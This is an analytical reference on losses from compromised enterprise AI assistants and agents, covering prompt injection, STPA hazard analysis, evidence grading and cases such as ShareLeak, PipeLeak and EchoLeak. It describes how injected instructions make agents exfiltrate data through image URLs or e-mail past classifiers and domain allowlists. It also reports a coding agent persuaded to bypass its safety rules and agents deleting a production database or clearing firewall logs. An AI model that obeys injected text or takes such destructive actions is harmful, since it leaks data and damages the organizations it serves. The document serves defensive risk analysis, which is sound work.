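# Losses from compromised enterprise AI assistants and agents, and how to use them in hazard identification

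## What counts as a compromise and what counts as a loss

An enterprise AI assistant answers employees' requests using the organization's own mail, documents or records. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI agent uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages, editing files or paying invoices. One product often does both. It can take over more work when it has access to more of a company's systems, but an outsider who gains influence over it also reaches those systems.

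A compromise is an event in which an outsider makes an assistant or agent, or the access it holds, serve the outsider's ends. The definition includes access because a thief who has copied an agent's password can use it without the agent. A loss is harm to something that a stakeholder values, such as secret data, working systems or money. Either can happen without the other. A researcher can take over an assistant in a harmless test, and an agent can wipe a database with no outsider involved.

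### How an assistant is built

Microsoft describes how its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, handles a request that an employee types in Word or another application. Copilot first searches the company's mail, chats and documents for relevant material and adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the expanded request to a language model and returns the answer to the application. Copilot can retrieve only what the signed-in employee has permission to open.

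That limit restricts what one hijacked session can reach, though a finance director's session can still reach a lot. It doesn't restrict who wrote the text the model reads. Employees have permission to open e-mails from strangers, so a stranger's e-mail can enter the model's input alongside a confidential contract.

Agents have more parts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies (CISA, 2026), lists tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows around the model, along with the privileges to act. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that these parts work in a loop. The model plans, decides whether to call a tool, and receives the tool's result as input to its next round of planning. Some tools come as add-ons, which are third-party components that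 the agent loads, such as skills, plugins or servers that provide tools.

The agent needs credentials to use a service. It may use the employee's, as Copilot does, or have its own keys and tokens, which are strings of characters that a service accepts as proof of identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that thieves can take these keys and tokens when organizations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or store them badly.

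### Why text can act as a command

Prompt injection is hiding instructions in content that a system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single run of text, and may follow instructions in either.

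David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that many security staff underrate prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, a problem they already know. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is data, which the database engine will then never execute. Language models have no equivalent setting. They predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to favour the user's instructions or by marking which text comes from outside, but David C doubts that either method will ever fully remove the vulnerability.

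He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges gets to act on their behalf. On this view, the damage depends mainly on which tools the model can use, and a designer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. An analyst who knows nothing about the latest attacks can still list the tools and consider what a hostile person would do with each. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A mail assistant that can send company documents while it reads strangers' messages breaks that rule.

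### Three routes

The route is how a compromise worked. An invented freight company can serve for all three.

- Manipulated model: a clerk asks the mail assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One comes from a stranger and contains, in type too faint to notice, an instruction to send back the newest customer contract. The assistant sends it.
- Stolen credentials or an ordinary software flaw: an outside vendor runs a sales agent that can read the freight company's customer database, and the vendor keeps the agent's access token on its own server. A thief breaks into the server, copies the token and downloads the database.
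- Malicious component: a developer gives his coding agent a free add-on that converts timetables. The add-on converts timetables and also copies the passwords stored on his machine.

All three have counterparts in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance: a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware, the theft of an agent's keys, and a third-party scheduling component that lets an attacker move from customer support into billing and refunds.

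The route matters first because it determines which defences work. A filter that catches hidden instructions might have saved the contract, but it would not have protected the database, because nobody manipulated the model in that case. The six agencies likewise note that an attacker who operates under an agent's identity bypasses the agent's behavioural guardrails. An attacker with a stolen token can do more damage than one who manipulates the model if the token carries wider permissions than the agent's tools use. In the database case, the freight company suffered the harm although the break-in happened at its vendor.

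It also affects which hazards get onto the list. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) defines harm to the organization that deploys an agent by two conditions. First, the organization's utility must fall, so that U(s′) < U(s₀), where s₀ is the state of affairs before the agent acted and s′ is the state after. Second, at least one of the agent's own actions must be a cause of the change. The agent took no action in the database theft, so the theft fails the second condition and is not owner-harm. This definition is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to test a gate that inspects an agent's actions, but a company that based its list of hazards on it would leave the theft out.

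A single compromise can involve more than one route. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses tools that look innocuous but carry hidden instructions in their descriptions. Such a case involves both a malicious component and a manipulated model, and it is better to record both than to choose between them.

### Losses and hazards in STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method long used in aviation. It starts with the losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable and works back to the behaviour that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* instructs analysts to identify the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and restate each value as a loss. Leaked information and a damaged reputation count as losses, as does injury. The description of a loss should not mention a cause or a component.

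Thomas defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. In his example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the wind carries it away from every town and nobody is hurt. The release is also the part that engineers can control. A hazard must be something to prevent, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly. By the same reasoning, "the assistant reads mail from strangers" is not a hazard, and "prompt injection succeeds" is a cause of one.

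Hazard identification is the step of a safety analysis that lists the hazards to examine, before anyone judges their risk. Thomas suggests listing no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards. He asks only for the worst case and leaves likelihood for later.

Incident catalogues often use "hazard" in a different sense from STPA. Ezell and colleagues quote the OECD's definition of an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A researcher's harmless break-in can be a hazard by this definition. In STPA, the break-in is a cause, and the hazard is the state it would bring about. Copying "hazards" from a catalogue into an STPA list will therefore mix events with states.

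For the freight company's mail assistant, one chain runs like this:

- Loss L-1: disclosure of confidential information.
- Hazard H-1: the mail system sends confidential content to an address with no right to it [L-1].
- Constraint C-1: the mail system must not send confidential content to such an address; if it does, it must detect the release and limit the damage [H-1].
- Unsafe control action U-1: the assistant gives the Send command while the message holds confidential content and the recipient has no right to it [H-1].

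The brackets let a reader trace each line back to a loss. H-1 is a hazard, like the toxic release, and L-1 is a loss, like the injury. If the message goes to an inactive address, H-1 has occurred without L-1.

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. To find such commands, the analyst first draws a control structure, a diagram in which commands run downward and feedback runs upward. Here the clerk directs the assistant and the assistant directs the mailbox, whose messages come back up as feedback. Injected text enters as feedback and takes effect as a command from above. Thomas then tests each command in four ways, and the Send command gives these results:

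| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | It sends the contract to a stranger (U-1) |
| Not given when needed | It never forwards a customs deadline to the person who must meet it |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | It sends a reply before the clerk has approved the draft |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | It goes on forwarding a client's mail to a contractor whose job has ended |

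All of these losses can happen without an attacker, since the assistant can also send the contract to a stranger by mistake. Doshi and colleagues run a similar analysis on an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and emails the people affected. In their example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting, and the agent tells colleagues the reason for the change. To prevent this loss of privacy, they propose a rule that no outgoing email may contain data private to anyone but its recipient, and they want software outside the model to enforce it at every tool call. In a formal model of the agent, the rules removed the leak while ordinary rescheduling still worked, but the enforcement software had yet to be built. An analyst who started from a list of known attacks would probably have missed this leak.

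### Five types of loss

Losses from compromised assistants and agents fall into five types. The right-hand column gives the closest match for each type among Zhang and Jiang's eight categories of harm to a deploying organization.

| Loss type | What the stakeholder loses | Nearest category in Zhang and Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosed | Secrecy of records, plans or passwords | Credential leak, privacy exposure, inner circle leak, exfiltration via tools |
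| Malicious code run or systems altered | Control over its own machines and settings | Hijacking, infrastructure exposure |
| Money taken | Funds or other transferable assets | None of its own |
| Data destroyed or service stopped | Records, or the use of a working system | Asset destruction |
| Response and liability | Staff time, investigators' fees, legal claims | Unauthorized autonomy, in part |

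The fit is loose because some of the eight categories, such as hijacking and exfiltration via tools, describe the attacker's method. The same hijacking can lead to a leak, a payment or a deleted archive. No category covers theft of money, although Zhang and Jiang label unauthorized transfers "financial harm" when they score a benchmark that includes such transfers.

Two of the five types are open to objection. A strict reader of the *STPA Handbook* could object that malicious code on a machine is a step toward a loss rather than a loss itself. We include it because companies value control of their own systems and have to rebuild machines they can no longer trust, even if they lost nothing else. Response and liability follow from nearly every other type, so they can easily be double counted. But they also occur alone, as when a company finds an exposed token and spends a week replacing keys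 that nobody had used. Slides on STPA from INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, list legal entanglements and negative business impact among losses, and include losses that somebody inflicts on purpose.

### Where the boundary runs

An attack in which the attacker uses AI as their own tool does not count as a compromise. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists a purported Chinese state-linked group, GTG-1002, that reportedly persuaded Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to bypass its safety rules and automated 80 to 90% of its intrusions at roughly 30 targets. The victims' systems were broken into, but the agent was acting for its own operators. Malware that starts a coding agent already installed on the victim's machine would be different, because the attacker then uses the victim's agent and its access.

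Misuse by insiders also doesn't count as a compromise here, because no outsider is involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an employee who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also to clear the firewall logs. The agent has the necessary permissions, so it clears the logs. A company's hazard list should still cover the resulting state, in which the firewall logs have been erased.

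A no-attacker failure is harm done by an agent that nobody manipulated. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classifies such events as safety failures, in which "no adversary supplied the trigger". In one such failure, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to an AI-written summary on the OECD's page *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). These events are not compromises, so counting them as attacks would inflate the total. They make a good comparison group because an STPA hazard is the same whatever caused it. If agents delete databases without an outsider's help, the hazard belongs on the list even if no attacker has ever tried to cause it.

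## Collecting the cases and grading the evidence

No single catalogue covers compromises of AI assistants and agents, so an analyst has to gather cases from several kinds of source and work out which of them describe the same event. Two findings published in April 2026 by Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, show most of the difficulties. ShareLeak concerned Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents, and PipeLeak concerned Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. In both, an outsider could write instructions into an ordinary form, and the agent that later read the form would e-mail customer records to the outsider. Published accounts differ on whether this was a test or a theft.

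### Where to look

| Kind of source | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident catalogues, such as the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and Enkrypt AI's Agent Incident Registry | Many cases in one place | Entries often rest on press stories |
| Attack catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS | How an attack worked, step by step | Tests and real attacks sit side by side |
| Vulnerability records and vendors' advisories | The product, the dates, and whether the vendor accepts the flaw | No victims, and nothing on stolen credentials |
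| Researchers' reports | The mechanism in detail | The researchers often sell the remedy |
| Victims' statements, breach notices, court filings | The loss, from someone in a position to know | Scarce, and usually thin on mechanism |
| Security and general press | Leads to all of the above | Headlines |

Searching only one of these sources misses cases. The CVE list is a public register of reported software flaws, each with its own number. Searching it for "prompt injection" would miss ShareLeak, because the entry, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), doesn't contain those words. Microsoft described the flaw as an exposure of sensitive information and classified its cause as command injection. PipeLeak had no CVE number on the day Capsule disclosed it, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated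 anyway* (2026).

### From a story to a record

The analyst should trace each story back to someone with direct knowledge, such as the victim, the vendor, an investigator who examined the logs, or the researcher who ran the test. The wording can change a lot as a story is retold, as it did in three accounts that go back to the same tests. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) attributes the PipeLeak data theft to "a Capsule demonstration". CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) says the flaws "could have allowed" outsiders to leak data. The security vendor Aviatrix begins its analysis with "An attacker exploited prompt injection vulnerabilities" and goes on to describe unauthorized access and stolen data.

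The next step is to merge duplicate cases. The flaw that Capsule calls ShareLeak also appears under its CVE number in PointGuard AI's *Copilot Studio Leak*, so a spreadsheet filled from both sources would count it twice. Automatic merging helps, but it can also combine separate cases. ThreatCluster, a news-grouping service, correctly grouped coverage from Dark Reading, CSO Online and VentureBeat into one item, *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities* (2026). But it also included the website of Noma, a firm that had found an earlier Agentforce flaw, and began the timeline with the June 2025 CVE entry for a different Copilot flaw.

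A workable rule is to count one flaw in one product as one case, and one attacker's campaign as one case however many organizations it hit. Under this rule, ShareLeak and PipeLeak are two cases, although Capsule announced them together. Victim counts go in a separate column so that a single report doesn't dominate the catalogue. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers PixelLeak, a report by the security firm Glow, which found that developers' coding agents had put private screenshots in public repositories. This could count as one case, as 300 if the unit is the organization, or as more than 13,000 if the unit is the screenshot. It involved no attacker, so it belongs in the comparison group under any count.

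For each case, the analyst then records the victim, the route, the loss and who confirmed the loss. The last entry needs the most care. A vendor can confirm that a flaw existed, but usually only the victim, or someone who has seen the victim's evidence, can confirm that data was taken, and the victim may prefer to say as little as possible. An attacker's claim is not confirmation by itself. If nobody has confirmed a loss, the field should read "nobody", because the next person may mistake an empty field for unfinished work and fill it from a headline.

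### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), the best-known public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its core is a matrix whose columns are tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, such as gaining a first foothold or getting data out. Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques for reaching that goal, some divided into sub-techniques. The catalogue also contains mitigations, and case studies that trace individual attacks through the matrix.

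MITRE ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*). MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). It added a group of techniques specific to agents, developed with the security firm Zenity, including planting false content in an agent's memory and sending data out through the agent's own tools.

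ATLAS has since grown faster. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry members added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that MITRE now publishes a release every month. MITRE can also respond between releases, as Sundar (2026) did with an investigation of the agent framework OpenClaw. The 27 May 2026 release contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). Analysts who cite ATLAS should therefore name the release, because a count can go out of date within weeks.

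MITRE marks each case study as either an incident (something an attacker did) or an exercise (a test by researchers or a hired team). Second-hand descriptions tend to drop the distinction. CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes them as documenting "real-world attacks". Counting the 33 case studies of September 2025 as 33 attacks would be badly wrong. MITRE's release notes give only the total, so separating incidents from exercises requires checking each entry.

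Even the entries marked as incidents need a second sort. Zenity contributed a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators passed commands to it through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. Real attackers were at work, and an AI service was involved. But they used the service as a message channel for their own malware, and nobody took over an organization's assistant, so SesameOp is not a compromise of the kind at issue here. A useful tally of ATLAS would put three questions to each entry:

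1. Did an attacker do this, or a tester?
2. Was an organization's own assistant or agent, or the access it held, turned against it?
3. Does the entry name a party that lost something?

Only entries that meet all three criteria are evidence of losses, and there is little reason for a catalogue of attackers' methods to include the information needed to judge the third.

### What "realized" means in ATLAS

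Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded its techniques by maturity, which it defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. It is "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident against an AI system.

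That last definition requires use by an attacker but doesn't mention a loss. A criminal who sends a poisoned e-mail to a company's mail assistant has used the technique in the real world, even if a filter stops the reply and the criminal gets nothing back.

A second problem is that the label belongs to the technique, and a technique covers many products. If a gang once used an agent's tools to send data out of a single company, the technique would count as realized from then on, even in a write-up of a harmless test on a different vendor's agent. So an analyst can't copy the label from a technique to a case that used it. In the rest of this reference, a realized loss is one that a real party suffered, so the text below uses "realized" in MITRE's sense only next to the name ATLAS.

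### Five evidence grades

The grades below apply to a claim about a case, that a certain route led to a certain loss.

| Grade | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Argued possible | A credible source explains how the compromise would work, but nobody has made it work |
| 2. Shown in a laboratory | Somebody made it work on a research set-up or a simplified copy |
| 3. Shown on a shipped product | Somebody made it work on a product that customers use, with no real party known to have been harmed |
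| 4. Attempted by an attacker | Somebody hostile tried it on a real organization and failed, or nobody has established the outcome |
| 5. Loss confirmed | A real party suffered the loss, and that party or someone who has seen its evidence has confirmed it |

One case can have two grades. If an intruder ran commands through a company's coding agent and later claimed to have copied its customer list, the company may confirm the commands but say nothing about the list. The case then gets grade 5 for malicious code and grade 4 for disclosure.

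The line between grades 2 and 3 causes the most argument, because customers assemble agents from a vendor's parts and a tester can assemble a weak one. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how Zenity replicated an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, and got the replica to e-mail customer data to an attacker's address. Copilot Studio is a shipped product, so the finding is grade 3 for agents of that design. It is grade 1 for McKinsey's own agent, which Zenity did not test and which may have had protections that the replica lacked. The analyst should note how the tester set the agent up, because a vendor will often reply that no sensible customer would set it up that way.

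Failures with no attacker can never have grade 4. Their route is "none", and they get grade 5 if the owner has confirmed the damage. Keeping the route visible stops them from being counted as attacks.

### How the grades relate to existing security scales

Security teams already use several scales that look similar. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the incident-response association FIRST maintains, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 includes a metric for exploit maturity with three substantive values:

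- Unreported: nobody knows of public exploit code or of attempts to use the flaw.
- Proof-of-concept: exploit code is public, but nobody has reported an attempt.
- Attacked: somebody has reported an attempt, successful or not, or tools exist that make exploiting the flaw easy.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to decide how urgently organizations should fix a flaw. The exploitation field in SSVC can be none, public proof of concept, or active. A rating of active requires reliable evidence that real attackers are using the exploit.

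SP 800-30, the risk-assessment guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates how relevant a threat event is to a particular organization. An event is confirmed if the organization has seen it, expected if the organization's peers or partners have seen it, anticipated if a trusted source has reported it, predicted if a trusted source has predicted it, and possible if a somewhat credible source has described it.

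| Evidence grade | ATLAS technique maturity | CVSS 4.0 exploit maturity | SSVC exploitation | SP 800-30 relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Argued possible | No value | Unreported | None | Possible or predicted |
| 2. Shown in a laboratory | Feasible | Unreported or proof-of-concept | None or public proof of concept | Possible or predicted |
| 3. Shown on a shipped product | Demonstrated | Unreported or proof-of-concept | None or public proof of concept | Predicted or anticipated |
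| 4. Attempted by an attacker | Realized | Attacked | Active | Anticipated, expected or confirmed |
| 5. Loss confirmed | Realized | Attacked | Active | Anticipated, expected or confirmed |

The mapping is approximate. Its last two rows are identical because none of the four scales separates an attempt from a loss, which is the main reason for having a fifth grade. Each scale was built for another purpose. People use CVSS and SSVC to decide which flaws to fix first, and for that decision, whether attackers have working code matters more than whether an earlier victim lost money. This is also why the two scales don't distinguish a laboratory result from a result on a shipped product. They track whether the code is public, and researchers who report a flaw responsibly often withhold it. A flaw can also be rated "attacked" because an easy tool exists, even if no one has attacked anything yet.

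SP 800-30 instead measures how close an event is to the reader's own organization. The same theft is "confirmed" for the company that suffered it, "expected" for its partners and "anticipated" for an unrelated company that read about it. This helps when setting weights for one company, but it doesn't grade the evidence itself.

CVSS and SSVC also apply only to software flaws. When an attacker uses a stolen token, the software may have worked as intended, leaving no flaw to score. A list of hazards built only from scored flaws will omit such attacks.

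### Grading the Capsule findings

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI harms and labels each group as an incident or a hazard. An AI system writes the summaries and the reasons for the labels, and the OECD warns that the pages don't represent its official views. One page, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, labels the Capsule findings as an incident with realized harm because the flaws "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and data left "despite patches and safety mechanisms". If that label were right, both findings would have grade 5.

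The researchers' account doesn't support it. VentureBeat interviewed Capsule's chief executive, and CSO Online received Capsule's disclosures before publication. Both attribute the results to Capsule's own tests, and neither names a customer that lost data. Help Net Security's launch announcement, *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026), says that "The risk is not theoretical", but supports this with vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered. Capsule came out of stealth with new funding on the day it published the findings, so it would have had a strong reason to mention a real theft if it had known of one.

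Microsoft also reported no exploitation of ShareLeak. According to VentureBeat, Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. In the CVE record, Microsoft rated exploitation as "unproven", the lowest substantive value in the older version 3.1 of CVSS, and CISA set its SSVC field to "none". STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's advisory data, gives the status as "Not Exploited". Microsoft's assessment carries more weight than usual because the company runs Copilot Studio on its own servers and could look for signs of abuse. However, CISA set its value on 24 January, and the last update to the record came on 1 April, two weeks before Capsule published the method. The evidence therefore does not rule out a later attack by someone who read the coverage and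 found an agent with the same weakness.

According to CSO Online, Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that such approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Claw Times, relaying VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had turned approval on by default when agents send e-mail. The new default suggests that Capsule's objection to the configuration had merit, but it doesn't show whether anyone's data was stolen, and Salesforce reported no victim.

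| | ShareLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Victim | None known | None known |
| Route | Manipulated model | Manipulated model |
| Loss shown in tests | Customer data disclosed | Customer records disclosed in bulk |
| Who confirmed the flaw | Microsoft | Salesforce, with the reservation about configuration |
| Who confirmed a loss | Nobody | Nobody |
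| Evidence grade | 3 | 3 |

Grade 3 is based on what people know, and a theft by this method would have been hard to notice. In Capsule's tests, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data went out anyway. Data-leak detection software raised no alarm because the agent used an e-mail function it was allowed to use. On the Salesforce side, the employee who started the agent saw no sign that records had left. VentureBeat advises companies to search their logs from 24 November, the day Capsule found the flaw, to 15 January. An outsider could have found it earlier, so the search should start from the day the company first connected an agent to a form. A hostile form entry in those logs would raise the case to grade 4, and a message carrying customer records to a stranger would raise it to grade 5.

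The OECD's page most likely went wrong because "exploited" can mean either that a tester made a flaw work or that a criminal used it. The phrase about patches probably comes from news coverage. VentureBeat's headline mentions the patch and then the leak, so readers could infer that the patch failed. The article itself reports that the data got past Microsoft's safety mechanisms during testing, and nothing in it indicates that the attack still worked after 15 January. Claw Times stated this misreading outright, reporting that a "four-month-old patch" had not fully prevented the leak (the patch was three months old). The phrase has some basis in Salesforce's case, because PipeLeak got around the company's September 2025 fix for ForcedLeak, an earlier flaw that Noma found, by sending the data out through e-mail instead.

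The monitor has judged other research into Microsoft's Copilot in the same way. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) treats flaws identified by researchers, including Johann Rehberger, as a "realized" attack that led to data theft, although the summary at the top of the same page says the flaws "could lead to privacy violations". OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) says a demonstration by the security firm Varonis indicates "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm", but a direct pathway to harm is roughly what the OECD's own definition calls a hazard. Three pages about one family of products aren't enough to estimate an error rate for the whole monitor. But ROGUE-AI corrected 76 of 253 incident records, which suggests that mislabelling is common enough to justify checking every record an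 analyst relies on.

### Headlines and severity scores

Some errors start in the source reports, before any catalogue records the case, because the wording can make researchers' findings look like real attacks. Okemwa (2026) covers a flaw that researchers found, but its title is *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test on an AI travel agent that Tenable's researchers built themselves and filled with dummy customer data, as Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* explains. No real card numbers or fares were lost, but the subtitle mentions leaked credit cards and a trip booked for $0, which sounds like a data breach and fraud at a travel company. Varonis calls ForcedLeak "not theoretical" and "actively exploitable", which a hurried reader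 can easily misread as saying that attackers were exploiting it.

Headlines can also leave out people's part in a failure. The PixelLeak story attributes the leak to AI agents, which did upload many of the screenshots. They needed a workaround because the command-line interface of GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers no way to attach images in private repositories. But Tom's Hardware also reports that developers at about a third of the affected companies were using gitshot, a tool for attaching screenshots, and that 93% of the images were in repositories under developers' own usernames. So developers had chosen a tool, or let agents publish from personal accounts, without checking where the images went. The cause field should list both the agents and the people, though the hazard is the same either way.

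Severity scores mislead in a quieter way, because they look like measurements of harm. The TechRadar story on SearchLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Varonis found, gives Microsoft's rating as "10/10 critical". A score like that describes what a successful attacker could do, and ShareLeak's shows how little the rest counts. Its base score is 7.5, because an outsider could reach the flaw over the network, with little difficulty, no account and no help from a user, and could read confidential data. CVSS 3.1 then multiplies the base by 0.91 because the exploit is unproven and by 0.95 because an official fix exists:

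7.5 × 0.91 × 0.95 ≈ 6.48, which rounds up to 6.5.

That is the temporal score STAR Labs lists. If reliable exploit code had been widely available, the first factor would have been 1 and the score 7.2. Going from an unproven exploit to one that anybody can run raises the score by only 0.7 points, and the formula has no term for actual losses.

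## Copilot exploits shown by researchers, with no known victims

Since early 2024, researchers have repeatedly made workplace AI assistants that customers were already using leak private data, and then reported the flaws to the vendors. Capsule's tests on Copilot Studio and Agentforce are late examples. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Nobody has publicly identified a customer who lost data through EchoLeak or the similar attacks on Slack, GitHub and Salesforce products.

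### How the data gets out

These attacks work only if the assistant reads text written by outsiders (such as e-mails, web forms or comments on code), it can retrieve private data, and there is some way for that data to leave. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and counted about a dozen products on which such attacks had already worked before EchoLeak.

Data often leaves through a feature that few people would think of as sending anything. If an assistant's answer includes an image hosted on another server, the user's browser requests the image from that server, and the address it requests can contain text. Injected instructions can make the model write a customer's name into the address, and whoever runs the server then finds the name in the access log. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if somebody clicks it.

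Microsoft 365 Copilot had a weakness of this kind well before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that let a phishing e-mail make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The flaw was found in February 2024 and fixed that July.

Removing any one of the three ingredients would stop the attack. Vendors have mostly worked on blocking the routes by which data can leave, probably because customers buy these products for the other two ingredients, reading mail and retrieving company data. Amazon stopped its Q for Business assistant from displaying links, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images, and Salesforce limited the addresses to which Agentforce can send output. But the model may still follow the injected text, so a researcher who finds another route can repeat the attack. PipeLeak used e-mail to get data out of Salesforce, and in June 2026 Varonis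 published a new route out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, about a year after Microsoft had closed the one EchoLeak used. A patch for one of these flaws is therefore not a good reason to remove the hazard from the list.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025. In the attack, an outsider e-mails an employee a message containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search brings up the outsider's message along with company material. The model follows the instructions, picks the most sensitive item in its input and writes it into the address of an image. The employee's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the item out.

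Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule that let the browser load images only from approved domains. Aim Labs got past all three. The image rule failed because the approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside web pages to make previews. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

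In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, an account from the researchers who found the flaw, Ravia (2025) writes that the attack could leak anything in the model's context. That covers the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams conversations. This is a lot of material, but much less than everything the company holds, because each question brings in only what the search returns.

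Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) also includes some early repair work in April. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June 2025, when Microsoft published its advisory for CVE-2025-32711 and Aim Labs released its research.

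"Zero-click" meant only that the employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything. The attack still didn't start until the employee asked Copilot about something the e-mail mentioned, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. Aim Security's demonstration video shows the victim doing this, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral also assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. An attacker could make such a question more likely by mentioning common office subjects in the e-mail, such as staff leave.

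So only employees who used Copilot were at risk, and a daily user could easily have set off the attack during ordinary work without being careless. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have helped. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting available to administrators would have prevented it either.

#### Two scores for one flaw

News reports usually give EchoLeak's CVSS score as 9.3, which is Microsoft's figure. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives 7.5. The record that the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces shows where they differ. A CVSS 3.1 base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage an exploit could do. Both organizations put the first part at 3.9. NVD put the damage at 3.6:

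3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5.

Microsoft judged that an attacker could also alter some data, and that the damage would spread beyond the vulnerable component. This raised the damage part to 4.7, and the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 when damage spreads:

1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

The gap between "high" and "critical" comes from two judgements about what an attacker could do.

#### "Real-world"

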